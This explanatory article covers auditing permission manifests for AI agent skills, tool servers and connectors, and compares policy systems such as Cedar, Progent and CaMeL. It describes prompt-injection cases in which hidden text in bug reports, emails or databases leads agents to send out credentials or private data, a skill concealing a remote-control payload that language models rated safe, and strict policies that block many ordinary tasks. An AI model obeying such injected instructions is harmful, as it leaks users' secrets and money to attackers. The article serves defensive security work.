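A sandbox enforces a manifest whether or not the manifest is accurate, so somebody has to check it. An audit looks for entries that the software doesn't need and for access that the manifest leaves out, in five steps:

1. List what the author declares. For an AgentBound server this is the manifest, for a skill it is the `allowed-tools` line and the description, and for a connector to an online service it is the set of OAuth scopes on the consent screen.
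2. Establish what the software can do, from its code, its instructions and test runs.
3. Compare the two lists.
4. Compare each update with the last version that somebody approved.
5. Compare the permissions with logs of actual use.

The second step takes the most work and causes most of the errors. AgentBound's generator uses a language model for this step, and its output exactly matched a handwritten manifest for 28 of 48 servers.

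### Over-declaration and under-declaration

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, define the comparison with sets. They start from a fixed list, T, of 29 capabilities, such as reading project files, making outgoing web requests and reading credentials. For a skill s:

```
D(s)                   capabilities in T that the skill's metadata declares
A(s)                   capabilities in T that its code and instructions contain
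U(s) = A(s) − D(s)     under-declaration: present but not declared
O(s) = D(s) − A(s)     over-declaration: declared but not present
```

The declaration is accurate if U(s) and O(s) are both empty. (The paper's own terms are under-specification and over-specification.)

A real skill for editing PowerPoint files declared that it reads, writes and lists files. Line 31 of one of its scripts decoded a block of encoded text and ran the result as code, so U(s) included both decoding and code execution. The hidden code contacted an outside machine every 30 seconds and let whoever controlled that machine run commands. Two language models classified the skill as safe despite receiving this evidence, and one model's stated reason was that a presentation editor needs to evaluate code. The skill was caught by a fixed rule that treats decoding text and then running it as high risk, regardless of a model's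 verdict.

Mistakes about A(s) distort both results. If an auditor overlooks a capability that the author declared, the audit reports an over-declaration that doesn't exist. If the author didn't declare the overlooked capability, the audit misses a real under-declaration.

### What the method found in 49,943 skills

Wu and colleagues build each set in two ways and combine the results. For D(s), a parser reads the structured fields and a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the prose description. For A(s), programs analyse the code and the model reads the instructions. The Python analyser can follow data from a source, such as an environment variable, through an encoding step to a network request. The JavaScript and shell analysers only match patterns within a single file. The model must support each capability it reports with a quotation from the skill, and a program discards any claim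 whose quotation doesn't appear there. This check removed 5.7 per cent of the model's claims.

The team collected the skills in early 2026 from the public registry of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They found 250,706 mismatches, of which 135,187 (54 per cent) were under-declarations and 115,519 were over-declarations. They found at least one mismatch in 91 per cent of the skills. The abstract's figure of 80 per cent leaves out mismatches that the team couldn't group with similar ones and counts skills with the same name as one skill.

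The evidence for over-declarations is weaker than the evidence for under-declarations, though the two appear almost equally common. Of the over-declarations, 72,042 come from skills that contain no code, where a model identified a capability in the description but nothing in the instructions to match it. Without these cases, under-declarations would make up 76 per cent of the mismatches.

Two people, one of them an author of the paper, checked 150 mismatches by hand. In the 122 cases where both could decide, the evidence supported the claimed capability 88 to 98 per cent of the time. This check didn't cover mismatches based on prose alone. In a separate sample of 69 skills, two models from other companies upheld only 61 per cent of the capability claims, and a three-model panel that included Claude estimated that the method finds 65 to 70 per cent of the capabilities present. The total therefore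 suggests that mismatches are common, but it isn't a reliable count.

Wu and colleagues also sorted 163,754 of the mismatches by apparent intent and attributed 18.9 per cent to malice. That share may be too high. They label it credential theft when a skill reads a credential and makes an outgoing request, but their method doesn't record where the request goes. A skill that sends a user's key to the service that issued it could therefore get the same label. They treat flagged skills as candidates for review.

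### Why Android apps declared too much

On Android, the usual mistake was requesting more permissions than an app needed. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes Stowaway, a program that finds the system functions an app calls, looks up the permissions they require and compares these with the app's manifest. Building the lookup table was the hard part, because Google's documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 functions, while the researchers' automated tests of Android 2.2 found 1,259 that had them.

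Felt and colleagues examined 940 apps and found that about a third requested permissions they didn't need. More than half of these apps had only one unnecessary permission, and 6 per cent had more than four. The researchers concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but got confused by poor documentation.

Android manifests tend to list too many permissions rather than too few because the operating system enforces them. A developer who forgets the camera permission finds out on the first test, because Android refuses to open the camera. An unnecessary permission never causes a failure, so it stays in the manifest. *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications* (2025) still counted an average of 7.7 "ghost" permissions per shopping app, which the code tries to use but the manifest omits, often because of third-party libraries. Because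 Android checks the manifest, an app can't get around a permission by leaving it out.

Later studies reported higher rates of over-declaration. In *Beyond Google Play* (2018), roughly 65 per cent of apps in Google's store and 82 per cent in Chinese stores requested at least one permission they didn't use. But these rates depend heavily on the analyser. *NatiDroid* (2021) showed that a tool ignoring native code, the part of an app written outside Java, wrongly marked permissions as unnecessary in 71.5 per cent of 9,475 third-party apps. Deleting those permissions would have broken working features.

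### Why skills declare too little

A skill's author has no comparable reason to complete the list, because `allowed-tools` only approves tools in advance and leaves the others callable. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, compared this field with the contents of 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, SkillsMP and ClawHub, which they scanned in July and August 2026. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 (12.7 per cent) declared any tools. The declarations compared with the skills' contents as follows:

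| Result | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Under-declares only | 300 | 39% |
| Over-declares only | 147 | 19% |
| Under-declares one kind of access and over-declares another | 157 | 20% |
| Matches | 166 | 22% |

Of the declarations, 59 per cent understated what the skill could do in at least one respect. They most often omitted shell commands and network access, and the permission they most often listed unnecessarily was file reading.

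On ClawHub, 17.7 per cent of listings made a declaration, and 88 per cent of those declarations understated the skill's access. On SkillsMP, the figures were 9.9 and 31 per cent. The paper doesn't establish why the marketplaces differed. ClawHub's skills may do more, since a skill that contains only writing advice has no access to understate. A few prolific publishers could also affect the rates, because one publisher supplied 266 of the listings.

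To infer what each skill could do, the team had a Claude model read every file and name the capabilities it found. They sorted the model's 70 distinct labels into eleven groups, five of which they could compare with tool names. Reading credentials and reading environment variables were not among the five because `allowed-tools` has no entry for either, so neither could make a skill count as under-declared.

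Metano Labs, where three of the paper's five authors work, builds and runs the scanner. The company keeps the model's instructions and scoring rubric private and hasn't released the scan data, and no outside group has evaluated the results. The human reviewers checked the scanner's verdicts about malicious intent, but the paper gives no error rate for the capability labels behind the 59 per cent figure. In a small check using test runs, 91 skills with declarations used a comparable capability in a sandbox, and 54 of them used one they hadn't declared, although some of that activity may have come from the agent running the skill.

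Even if the labels are right, leaving a tool out of `allowed-tools` isn't always a mistake, because the user still gets permission prompts for it. Declaring too much is riskier, and 304 of the 770 listings did so. The study is better evidence that `allowed-tools` is a poor guide to what a skill does than that authors are hiding anything.

If agents enforced skill manifests, as SkillGuard proposes, authors would discover missing entries during testing. The remaining errors would probably shift towards over-declaration, as on Android.

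### Auditing the connectors in ChatGPT and Claude

Online services enforce OAuth scopes, so a connector's developer has the same incentive as an Android developer to request too much. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) reviewed 100 apps that worked with Google Drive and found that 64 requested unnecessary permissions. All 64 requested access to every file in the user's Drive. Forty-eight apps could have replaced an unnecessary scope with one limited to individual files.

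Zhu and colleagues did a similar audit of the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered in 2025. They recorded the scopes that each connector requested when a user linked an account, then listed the actions it offered. MiniScope's solver computed the smallest set of scopes that covered those actions. Finally, they counted the API methods that each set of scopes allowed:

| Connector | Requested | Sufficient | Excess |
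|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| Claude, Google Storage | 45 | 27 | 18 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT, Google Storage | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude, Gmail | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Claude, Google Calendar | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Six of the nine configurations requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail and Google Calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete items, although they offered only read features. Its Dropbox connector could also see who else had access to the user's files. Claude's Google Storage connector requested too much because of an optional scope for changing and deleting files. The paper's text lists that scope under Google Drive, so the label "Google Storage" is probably a mistake.

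The "sufficient" figures count everything the smallest scopes allow, which may still be more than the connector uses. The differences also don't show how serious an excess is. The three extra methods for Claude's Notion connector might be harmless, or one might delete a page, so an auditor needs to read the methods' names as well as count them.

These results date from December 2025, and either company could have changed its connectors since then. An administrator can repeat the audit by starting a new connection, copying the scopes from the consent screen and comparing them with the connector's current list of actions. If a formerly read-only connector can now send mail, its scope for sending mail is no longer excessive.

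### What code analysis and test runs miss

Static analysis examines software without running it. It can cover every file, including rarely used features, but it may miss code that a program downloads or assembles while running. In the PowerPoint example, the analyser detected that the skill decodes and runs code but didn't list a network connection, because the address was inside the encoded text. Static analysis can also report too much, since a script may contain a function that nothing calls.

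A sandbox run records what happens, but only for the inputs the tester tries. In the study by Pandey and colleagues, static analysis found evidence of shell access in half of the listings, while only about one in twelve used a shell during a test run. One group of skills included a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration. None of the skills' other files mentioned the script, so the test agent never ran it.

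Auditors who rely on test runs can also mistake the agent's own behavior for the skill's. For a small group of listings, the team ran the agent with and without the skill. Every run without the skill included shell commands and reads of environment variables, so the same actions in a run with the skill weren't evidence that the skill caused them.

The two methods often find different problems. Of 3,339 listings that at least one method flagged as risky, both flagged only 978. An auditor has good reason to use both, but their results support different conclusions. With a comparison run, a sandbox can show that a capability is present but not that one is absent, so failing to observe a type of access in a test run is not enough reason to delete its entry from a manifest. A safer way to test a seemingly unnecessary entry is to block that access in a sandbox and run all of the server's normal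 tasks.

### Comparing an update with the approved version

An audit applies only to the version that the auditor examined. *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (2016) found that about 25,000 apps added permission requests every three months. Tool servers change too. The official MCP registry keeps versions of some server details, but not of tool definitions. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined the versioned details and found that, among servers with several versions, 40.6 per cent had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier, and 4.2 per cent had moved to a different host.

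Security researchers call it a "rug pull" when a server passes review and then turns malicious. *MCP-38* lists several ways this can happen, including new tool descriptions, a different host, a back door behind the same interface and a compromised dependency. The change can also happen in small steps that each look harmless.

Many updates give an agent new powers without malicious intent. Version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands, accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 also let the agent choose which shell would interpret the command. An administrator's rule about safe commands might assume one shell and fail with another. A capability manifest would list the ability to run commands for both versions, so comparing the two manifests would not show this change.

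Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, compare the schemas of a tool's arguments instead. Their program keeps an approval only if the new schema allows no new values for arguments that could affect where an action goes, what it acts on or how it runs. Unless someone has marked an argument as harmless, the program assumes that it could. They tested this rule and three simpler ones on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers:

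| When the user has to approve a tool again | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Any change to the schema or description | 2,004 |
| Any change to the schema | 1,197 |
| Only changes that would make old calls fail | 617 |
| Only changes that might allow something new | 645 |

The third rule needs the fewest approvals, but it often requires them for the wrong changes. At least 333 of its 617 prompts concerned updates that only narrowed what a tool accepted. It produced no prompt for 412 updates that let a tool accept something new, and the team judged that at least 76 of those meaningfully affected what the agent could do. The last rule flags all 412 and produces only 28 more prompts than the third. The changes came from a small number of servers, so the experiment doesn't show how common they are elsewhere.

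An audit has to compare each update with the version the user approved, not with the previous version. Suppose one update lets a tool accept unnamed extra fields, and the next names one of those fields and uses it as a destination for reports. The second update adds nothing new when compared only with the first, which already allowed the extra field.

Few agents make this comparison. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a schema widens, though they couldn't determine this for two of them. One product has an optional check that flags every change. None of the four rules helps if a server changes its behaviour but keeps the same schema.

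### Signatures, pinned versions and expiry dates

*ETDI* (2025) proposes signed MCP tool definitions that list the OAuth scopes each tool requires. A publisher who changes a definition must issue and sign a new version. The client checks the signature, compares the definition with the one the user approved, and prompts the user to approve the new one if they differ. *Clawed and Dangerous* recommends running these checks before the tool's description reaches the model, since the description may contain an attack.

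*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out that a signature on a release covers any hidden routine or compromised dependency along with the rest of the code. Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could inspect a skill, list its capabilities and tie that list to the exact version inspected. The assessor's signature would then certify an audit as well as the source. They haven't built such a system, and the assessor's analysis could still miss things.

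Pinning a version means running only the exact release that the reviewer approved. For a local server, this prevents unnoticed changes to the package, but it also delays security fixes until someone reviews the next release. The pin has to include the package's dependencies. In the skills study, 2,830 of the 2,871 listings that declared dependencies (99 per cent) left at least one without a fixed version. A user could therefore reinstall the dependencies of an unchanged skill folder and get different code.

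A client can't pin the code of a remote server, because the server's operator can replace it at any time. The client can record the server's host and tool definitions and stop if either changes. *Same Name, Different Server* advises clients to ask for consent again when the host changes. But neither check would detect an operator who starts copying users' data while keeping the same host and definitions.

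An expiry date on the approval helps most if renewal includes a new audit. Otherwise, someone could click "renew" and extend the approval to software that nobody has examined. Approvals for higher-risk access could expire sooner, so that reviewers spend their time on servers that handle credentials or send data outside the company.

### Checking permissions against logs

Logs can reveal behaviour that a short test run missed, because they cover months of real tasks. An administrator can list the permissions an agent holds and mark the ones it has used. The unused ones are candidates for removal, but a permission for closing the annual accounts may go unused for eleven months and still be necessary. The sandbox or gateway that enforces the permissions should write the log, because a compromised server could omit its own actions.

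A list of permitted calls may not reveal an attack. *Clawed and Dangerous* describes a coding agent that follows instructions hidden in a bug report, reads the user's cloud credentials and sends them to an outside address. The log records only a file read and a web request, both routine, and the theft goes unnoticed for days. A more useful log would connect each call to the user's request, the step in the agent's plan and the data that prompted it. An investigator could then see that the web request contained the credentials and that the instruction to send them came from the bug report.

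Researchers have not yet tested agents systematically for this last kind of gap. *Clawed and Dangerous* reviewed ten security benchmarks for agents and found that none includes a permission manifest, so none measures whether tools exceed their declared permissions. The benchmarks also don't test whether an operator can withdraw a permission from a running agent.

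## Choosing between a manifest and a policy language

Even an accurate manifest may be too crude to state what its user wants. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails and pay refunds, and the owner sets five rules:

1. Never delete a file.
2. Keep each refund under $100.
3. Pay at most $500 in refunds a day.
4. Email only people who are already in the thread.
5. Send nothing from the shop's private files to anyone outside.

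### Which schemes can state the rules

A rule on arguments can check the details of a single call, such as the amount of a refund, which a capability list or a scope cannot do. A rule with memory can also use a record of earlier calls. Data-flow tracking records where each piece of data came from. In the table, data-flow rules are assumed to have access to a call's arguments as well.

| Rule | Capability list | Scope hierarchy | Rule on arguments | Rule with memory | Data-flow tracking |
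|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file deletion | Yes | Yes, if a sufficient scope lacks deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refunds under $100 | No | Only if the service offers such a scope | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At most $500 a day | No | No | No | Yes | No, without a running total |
| Email only within the thread | No | No | Only for a fixed list of people | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing private sent outside | Only by refusing files or email | Only by refusing files or email | No | Crudely | Yes |

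The owner can state the first rule by leaving file deletion off the list. They should leave off file writing too, since an agent that can write to a file can empty it. For the second rule, a list can only allow all refunds or none.

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the day's total. Six refunds of $99 satisfy the second rule and come to $594. To apply the third rule, a program has to keep a running total that every copy of the agent shares.

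The fourth rule needs a program that looks up each thread's participants. It also protects less than it seems to, because a thief who writes to the shop becomes a participant. The fifth rule is the hardest, because a rule with memory could stop all outgoing email once the agent has opened a private file, but that would also stop harmless replies. Data-flow tracking can stop the messages that draw on the file and let the others through.

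Each step gives the reviewer more to check. A capability list takes seconds to read, but to check a scope, the reviewer has to consult the service's documentation. To check a rule on arguments, the reviewer has to know what each argument means. If the refund tool counts in cents, "amount under 100" blocks every refund of a dollar or more. The reviewer also has to find any other tool that pays out money, such as one that issues store credit.

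A rule that takes past actions into account depends on the software that records them. Suppose the shop has paid $450 today and two agents each request $50 at the same moment. If the program checks both requests before it updates the total, it will pay $550. With data-flow tracking, the reviewer has to check the rules, the labels on the data, and the software that passes the labels along.

### When one rule can cancel another

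In a plain list of allowances, every entry only adds authority. A reviewer can compare two versions by subtracting one list from the other, and whatever remains is new. Rules that forbid things end this convenience. Here are two rules for the refund agent in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS):

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount < 100 };

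forbid(principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.orderAgeDays > 30 };
```

A customer requests $40 back on an order from 45 days ago. The first rule permits the refund and the second forbids it. Cedar would block the refund because a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", while a system that applies the first matching rule would allow it. In SkillGuard, the outcome would depend on the priority number of each entry. A reviewer who reads either rule alone can't tell what the agent may do.

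The difference is easy to state with sets, where each letter stands for the calls that one rule matches:

```
list of allowances    allowed = A1 ∪ A2 ∪ ...
permit and forbid     allowed = (P1 ∪ P2 ∪ ...) − (F1 ∪ F2 ∪ ...)
```

Deleting a permission from a manifest always reduces what the agent may do, but deleting a forbid rule from a policy can let the agent do more. For example, if an update removes the rule that forbids refunds on old orders, the policy gets shorter and the agent can pay more refunds.

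Conditions can make two versions of a policy hard to compare, even without a "forbid". Suppose an update replaces "under $100" with "under $200, if the order is at most 10 days old". The agent can now refund $150 on a recent order but can no longer refund $50 on an older one. Neither version is narrower than the other, and a line-by-line comparison shows only that the rule changed.

Errors can also change the outcome, because Cedar ignores any rule that produces one (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024). If the shop's system supplies no age for an order, the second rule produces an error and the first permits the refund. Cedar's validator guards against this by checking the rules against a description of the data before anyone uses the rules. It also requires a rule to check that an optional value exists before reading it.

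### Comparing two policies with a solver

Automated analysis can restore much of what the plain list offered. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language designed to be simple enough for a program to compare any two policies. The program uses an SMT solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The solver looks for a request that one policy allows and the other refuses. If it finds one, the reviewer gets that request as an example.

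The paper illustrates this with a to-do application. One rule lets every user create lists and see the ones they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. Someone merges the two into a single rule with an exception for interns. The solver finds that the versions differ, because interns can see their own lists under the old rules but not under the new one. An extra condition fixes this by limiting the exception to creating lists.

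On the paper's example applications, translating and solving such a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. Cedar also made everyday decisions faster than two other policy languages, by 28.7 to 35.2 times for OpenFGA and 42.8 to 80.8 times for Rego. Cedar's own designers ran these comparisons. They also used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to prove properties of the design, such as that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit".

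The designers gave up some expressiveness to get this. Cedar has no general loops, and AWS lists other omissions, including regular expressions (a notation for complex text patterns) and floating-point numbers. Cedar also doesn't store information between requests, but an application can supply facts about a request, such as the time. A shop whose software tracks the day's refund total could supply that too.

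Within those bounds, a detailed policy can be easier to review than a long manifest. AWS publishes a command-line tool that reports whether a new set of Cedar rules is equivalent to the old set or more permissive than it. For the refund update above, the solver could produce an example of a newly allowed action, such as a $150 refund on a five-day-old order, which a shop owner can judge without reading any Cedar.

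### What the solver leaves open

The solver can prove that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but it can't prove that either policy matches what the user wants. If both versions allow refunds to any bank account, the solver will correctly report no change.

The same gap appears when software translates rules from plain English. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), companies have been able since March 2026 to write rules for agents in English, have the service convert them to Cedar, and enforce them at a gateway between the agents and their tools. AWS says the service checks the converted rules against the tools' schemas and uses automated reasoning to test safety conditions.

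AWS's documentation gives the example of letting a refund agent process refunds when the amount is less than $500. The Cedar version compares each refund's amount with 500. An owner who meant $500 a day would get a valid rule that permits any number of $499 refunds. AWS warns that the English description must be clear and unambiguous, but people often don't notice ambiguity in their own writing.

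A reviewer can narrow the gap by writing a few properties that must always hold, such as "no refund of $100 or more", and having the solver look for exceptions. A few such properties are easier to review than fifty detailed rules, but someone still has to think of them. The solver also doesn't check the facts behind each request, so it would not detect that the software listing a thread's participants had included a stranger.

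### Progent's changing policies

Fixed rules suit an agent that does one job. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, point out that a general assistant needs different permissions for every task, and may not know which ones until it is working. Each Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. Progent checks the rules that forbid a call first, then the rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent an error with the reason, and the agent can try another way.

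A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the account and post to Slack. A solver finds that the new policy allows something the old one didn't, so it needs approval.
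3. The agent learns that the account name is `alice`. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name. The solver confirms that this only removes permissions, so Progent applies it at once.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes adding the email tool, the solver flags the addition and the approver can refuse.

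Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning the set of allowed calls can't grow without approval. Their formal definition also covers changes that add some calls and remove others, which Progent treats as expansions.

The same method could handle the shop's fourth rule. After the agent reads a thread, the model can limit outgoing email to the people in it.

### How well Progent's policies worked

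On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with attacks planted in the data, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the share from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

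These results are little evidence of how well the solver works, because the team imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion, whatever the solver's verdict. The low rates show that GPT-4o usually wrote good policies. Its first policies alone, without updates, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5 per cent. When the team denied every expansion, the rate fell to slightly below 1.0 per cent, and when a person reviewed each policy, it fell to zero. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

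*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, found Progent less secure on the same benchmark. Progent let through at least 20 of 629 attacks (3.2 per cent) and completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival's designers ran this comparison with adapted software, so it isn't a neutral test either.

In Progent, companies can add fixed rules that apply to every task. Shi and colleagues say that the combined policy then allows no more than the fixed rules do, but their algorithm doesn't ensure this. If the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the task's policy can allow it. Only an explicit "forbid" holds for every task, so an administrator who wants to rule out file deletion has to forbid it, whereas in a manifest it would be enough to leave it out.

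### Relying on a model to write the rules

The systems Conseca and DRIFT also use a language model to generate policies for agents. Shi and colleagues criticise both for relying on the model without a deterministic check of the policy. However, their own check covers only changes to a policy, not the first version. If the first policy allows email to anyone, the solver does not reject it, and the model does not have to narrow it later.

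*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that an attack in a tool's output may cause an update that relaxes those policies. Requiring approval for updates that expand permissions addresses the second problem if the approver pays attention. The first problem remains, because models often chose the wrong permissions in the tests by Yan and colleagues. However, those tests involved files and shell commands, which are harder to predict than the tools in AgentDojo.

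Tests written by a policy's own designers can also make it look better than it is. Zabolotnii tried his mandatory checks for coding agents on 124 cases that another company's model wrote without seeing the checks. They missed 35 of the 79 planted faults. He concludes that no way of combining checks can make up for a missing one.

There is still a reasonable case for model-written policies. Without them, most people would give an agent one broad permission for everything, and a policy that stops most attacks is better than that. The benchmarks support using such a policy as an additional layer, but not as a replacement for a fixed limit on payments.

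### CaMeL and the origin of data

Progent checks what an agent does with its tools but doesn't track where the contents of a message came from. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, does. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. This model never sees the email.
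2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email. Labels can also record who may read a piece of data, and anything derived from the data inherits them.
5. Before the program sends the reminder, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their labels. If the address isn't one the user trusts, the system can ask for approval.

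(CaMeL's designers call the labels "capabilities", which has nothing to do with the entries in a manifest.)

Text hidden in the email can change the address that the quarantined model returns, but it can't add a step to the program. It can still affect a choice that the program already contains. If the shop's program includes the step "pay the refund if the customer is entitled to it", a customer may get a refund by lying.

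CaMeL could enforce the shop's fifth rule by labelling private files as readable only by staff and refusing to send anything with that label to a customer. But it would also block a reply that quotes the returns policy if the policy were in a private folder, and someone would have to relabel the document or approve the message.

Such refusals seem to be common. In *SecureClaw*'s comparison, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, about half as many as Progent. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which also presents a competing system, reports that CaMeL with its policies on completed 18 of 48 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Both the competing system and CaMeL without policies completed roughly twice as many. This suggests that the policies, rather than the split between two models, caused most of the failures.

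### CaMeL with several agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives instructions to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three agents that each used CaMeL. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent, summarized them, and told a notification agent to send the summary to Julie on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outside address.

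The first two agents treated that text as data. The coordinating agent then included the text in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's privileged model read the hidden instruction and wrote a program that sent the email.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and passes the labels along. In the team's extension of AgentDojo to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Ordinary CaMeL therefore stopped nearly all the attacks in the benchmark, but no longer guaranteed that it would stop them all. Multi-CaMeL made agents complete fewer tasks, but the reduction was modest for the strongest models, so results from older models may overstate how much this kind of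 protection reduces task completion.

### Rules about a sequence of calls

A system that examines one call at a time can't apply the shop's daily limit unless something else keeps the total. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks each tool call against rules in Cedar, Rego or a simpler format. Microsoft acknowledges that, as of April 2026, the toolkit didn't link calls in a sequence where each call is allowed but together they do harm.

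CaMeL's policies also check only one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. It translates the program into a diagram of all the steps the program could take, and a model checker searches every path through the diagram for one that breaks a rule. In one example, a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If the program lacks the approval step, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the language model can repair the program before the agent does any work.

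The check can express rules such as "every open ticket must eventually be closed". It can't total refunds against a daily limit, because it leaves conditions on actual values to CaMeL at run time and because the limit spans many separate programs. It also treats every loop as if it could stop or continue at any point, so it can reject a safe program.

Rules about the order of actions are starting to appear in products. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes Dogwood, an open-source language that lets companies restrict an agent's actions over time as well as a tool's arguments. Spending limits can often be simpler. If the payment service can refuse to pay more than $500 a day from the agent's account, the limit holds whichever agent makes the request, and the shop doesn't need to track the total itself.

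### Permissions that are harmful together

Reading private files and emailing customers may each be acceptable, but an agent with both permissions can leak the files. One response is to forbid the combination, which is a crude substitute for data-flow tracking but requires no labels. Reviewers can then no longer assess a permission alone, because whether the agent may send email depends on its other permissions.

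Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes combining such prohibitions with an upper limit for each job role and a program that estimates what the current task needs. To prepare a test of this design, he invented 600 office tasks and labelled each with the smallest set it required from a list of 15 permissions. At first, 46 tasks needed more than their role allowed. After he revised both the company policy and the tasks, 3 did. This shows that sample tasks can expose mistakes in a policy before anyone depends on it, though Noyan says it doesn't show that the design works in practice.

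Fifteen permissions make 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, so nobody will review every combination by hand. With the single ceiling that Parkinson and colleagues propose, a company only has to mark which permissions bring in untrusted input, give access to sensitive data, or let the agent act externally.

Splitting the permissions between two agents helps only if the agents can't influence each other. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a review should therefore cover the agents that an agent can influence as well as its own permissions. He calls this principle least autonomy. His method links agent U to agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if the two can communicate, provided that their permissions lie far enough apart in the company. The distance between two different resources is:

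```
distance = F / 2^(2D + 1)

D = depth of the smallest unit of the company that contains both
    (0 for the whole company, 1 for a department)
F = a factor from 1 to 2, higher for more sensitive resources
```

Suppose the shop splits its agent in two. The mail agent writes customer notes in the support department. The refund agent reads those notes and the payment records in the finance department. Only the whole company contains both, so D is 0. With an F of 1.35, the distance is 0.675. If the notes and the records belonged to one department, the distance would be 0.169. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would link the agents only in the first case. The mail agent's review would then have to take refunds into account, although the mail agent can't pay any.

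This method finds designs that deserve a closer look, and Parisel says a link isn't evidence of an actual flow of data. The formula places two highly sensitive resources in the same department at most 0.25 apart, but two harmless ones in different departments at least 0.5 apart. A company whose worst risk lies inside its finance department would therefore need a low threshold, which would also produce a link for every interaction between departments. Parisel illustrates the method with an example company and hasn't measured how many real problems it finds.

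Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, list limits on aggregation among the main problems that existing systems leave unsolved.

### How to choose

A good place to start is the harm the agent could cause. If the worst outcome is a spoiled draft, a short capability list and a sandbox are probably enough. An agent that pays money needs limits on amounts and recipients, and an agent that handles secrets needs either data-flow tracking or no way to send data outside. In each case, software outside the model should enforce the limits. In an internal Microsoft test with 60 prompts, the policy violation rate was 26.67 per cent with safety instructions alone.

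A fixed policy becomes less useful as tasks become more varied. The shop's agent does the same two jobs every day, so a person can write its rules once and test them properly. A general assistant needs either broad permissions or a new policy for each task. In practice, a language model will write those policies, and a person should set a few limits that the model can't change.

The choice also depends on the reviewer's skills. A security team can maintain Cedar rules and read a solver's report. Most shop owners can't, though they can judge a list of permissions or an example of a refund that a rule change would newly allow. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the system's policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble with such policies himself and is nervous about any design that expects end users to think about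 them.

False refusals can undo the benefit of a strict policy. If an agent fails at half its ordinary tasks, people will switch the policy off or approve every exception without reading it. Before enforcing a policy, a company can run it in a mode that records what it would have blocked, as Noyan's design allows. A few weeks of records would show how many legitimate replies and refunds the policy would have stopped.

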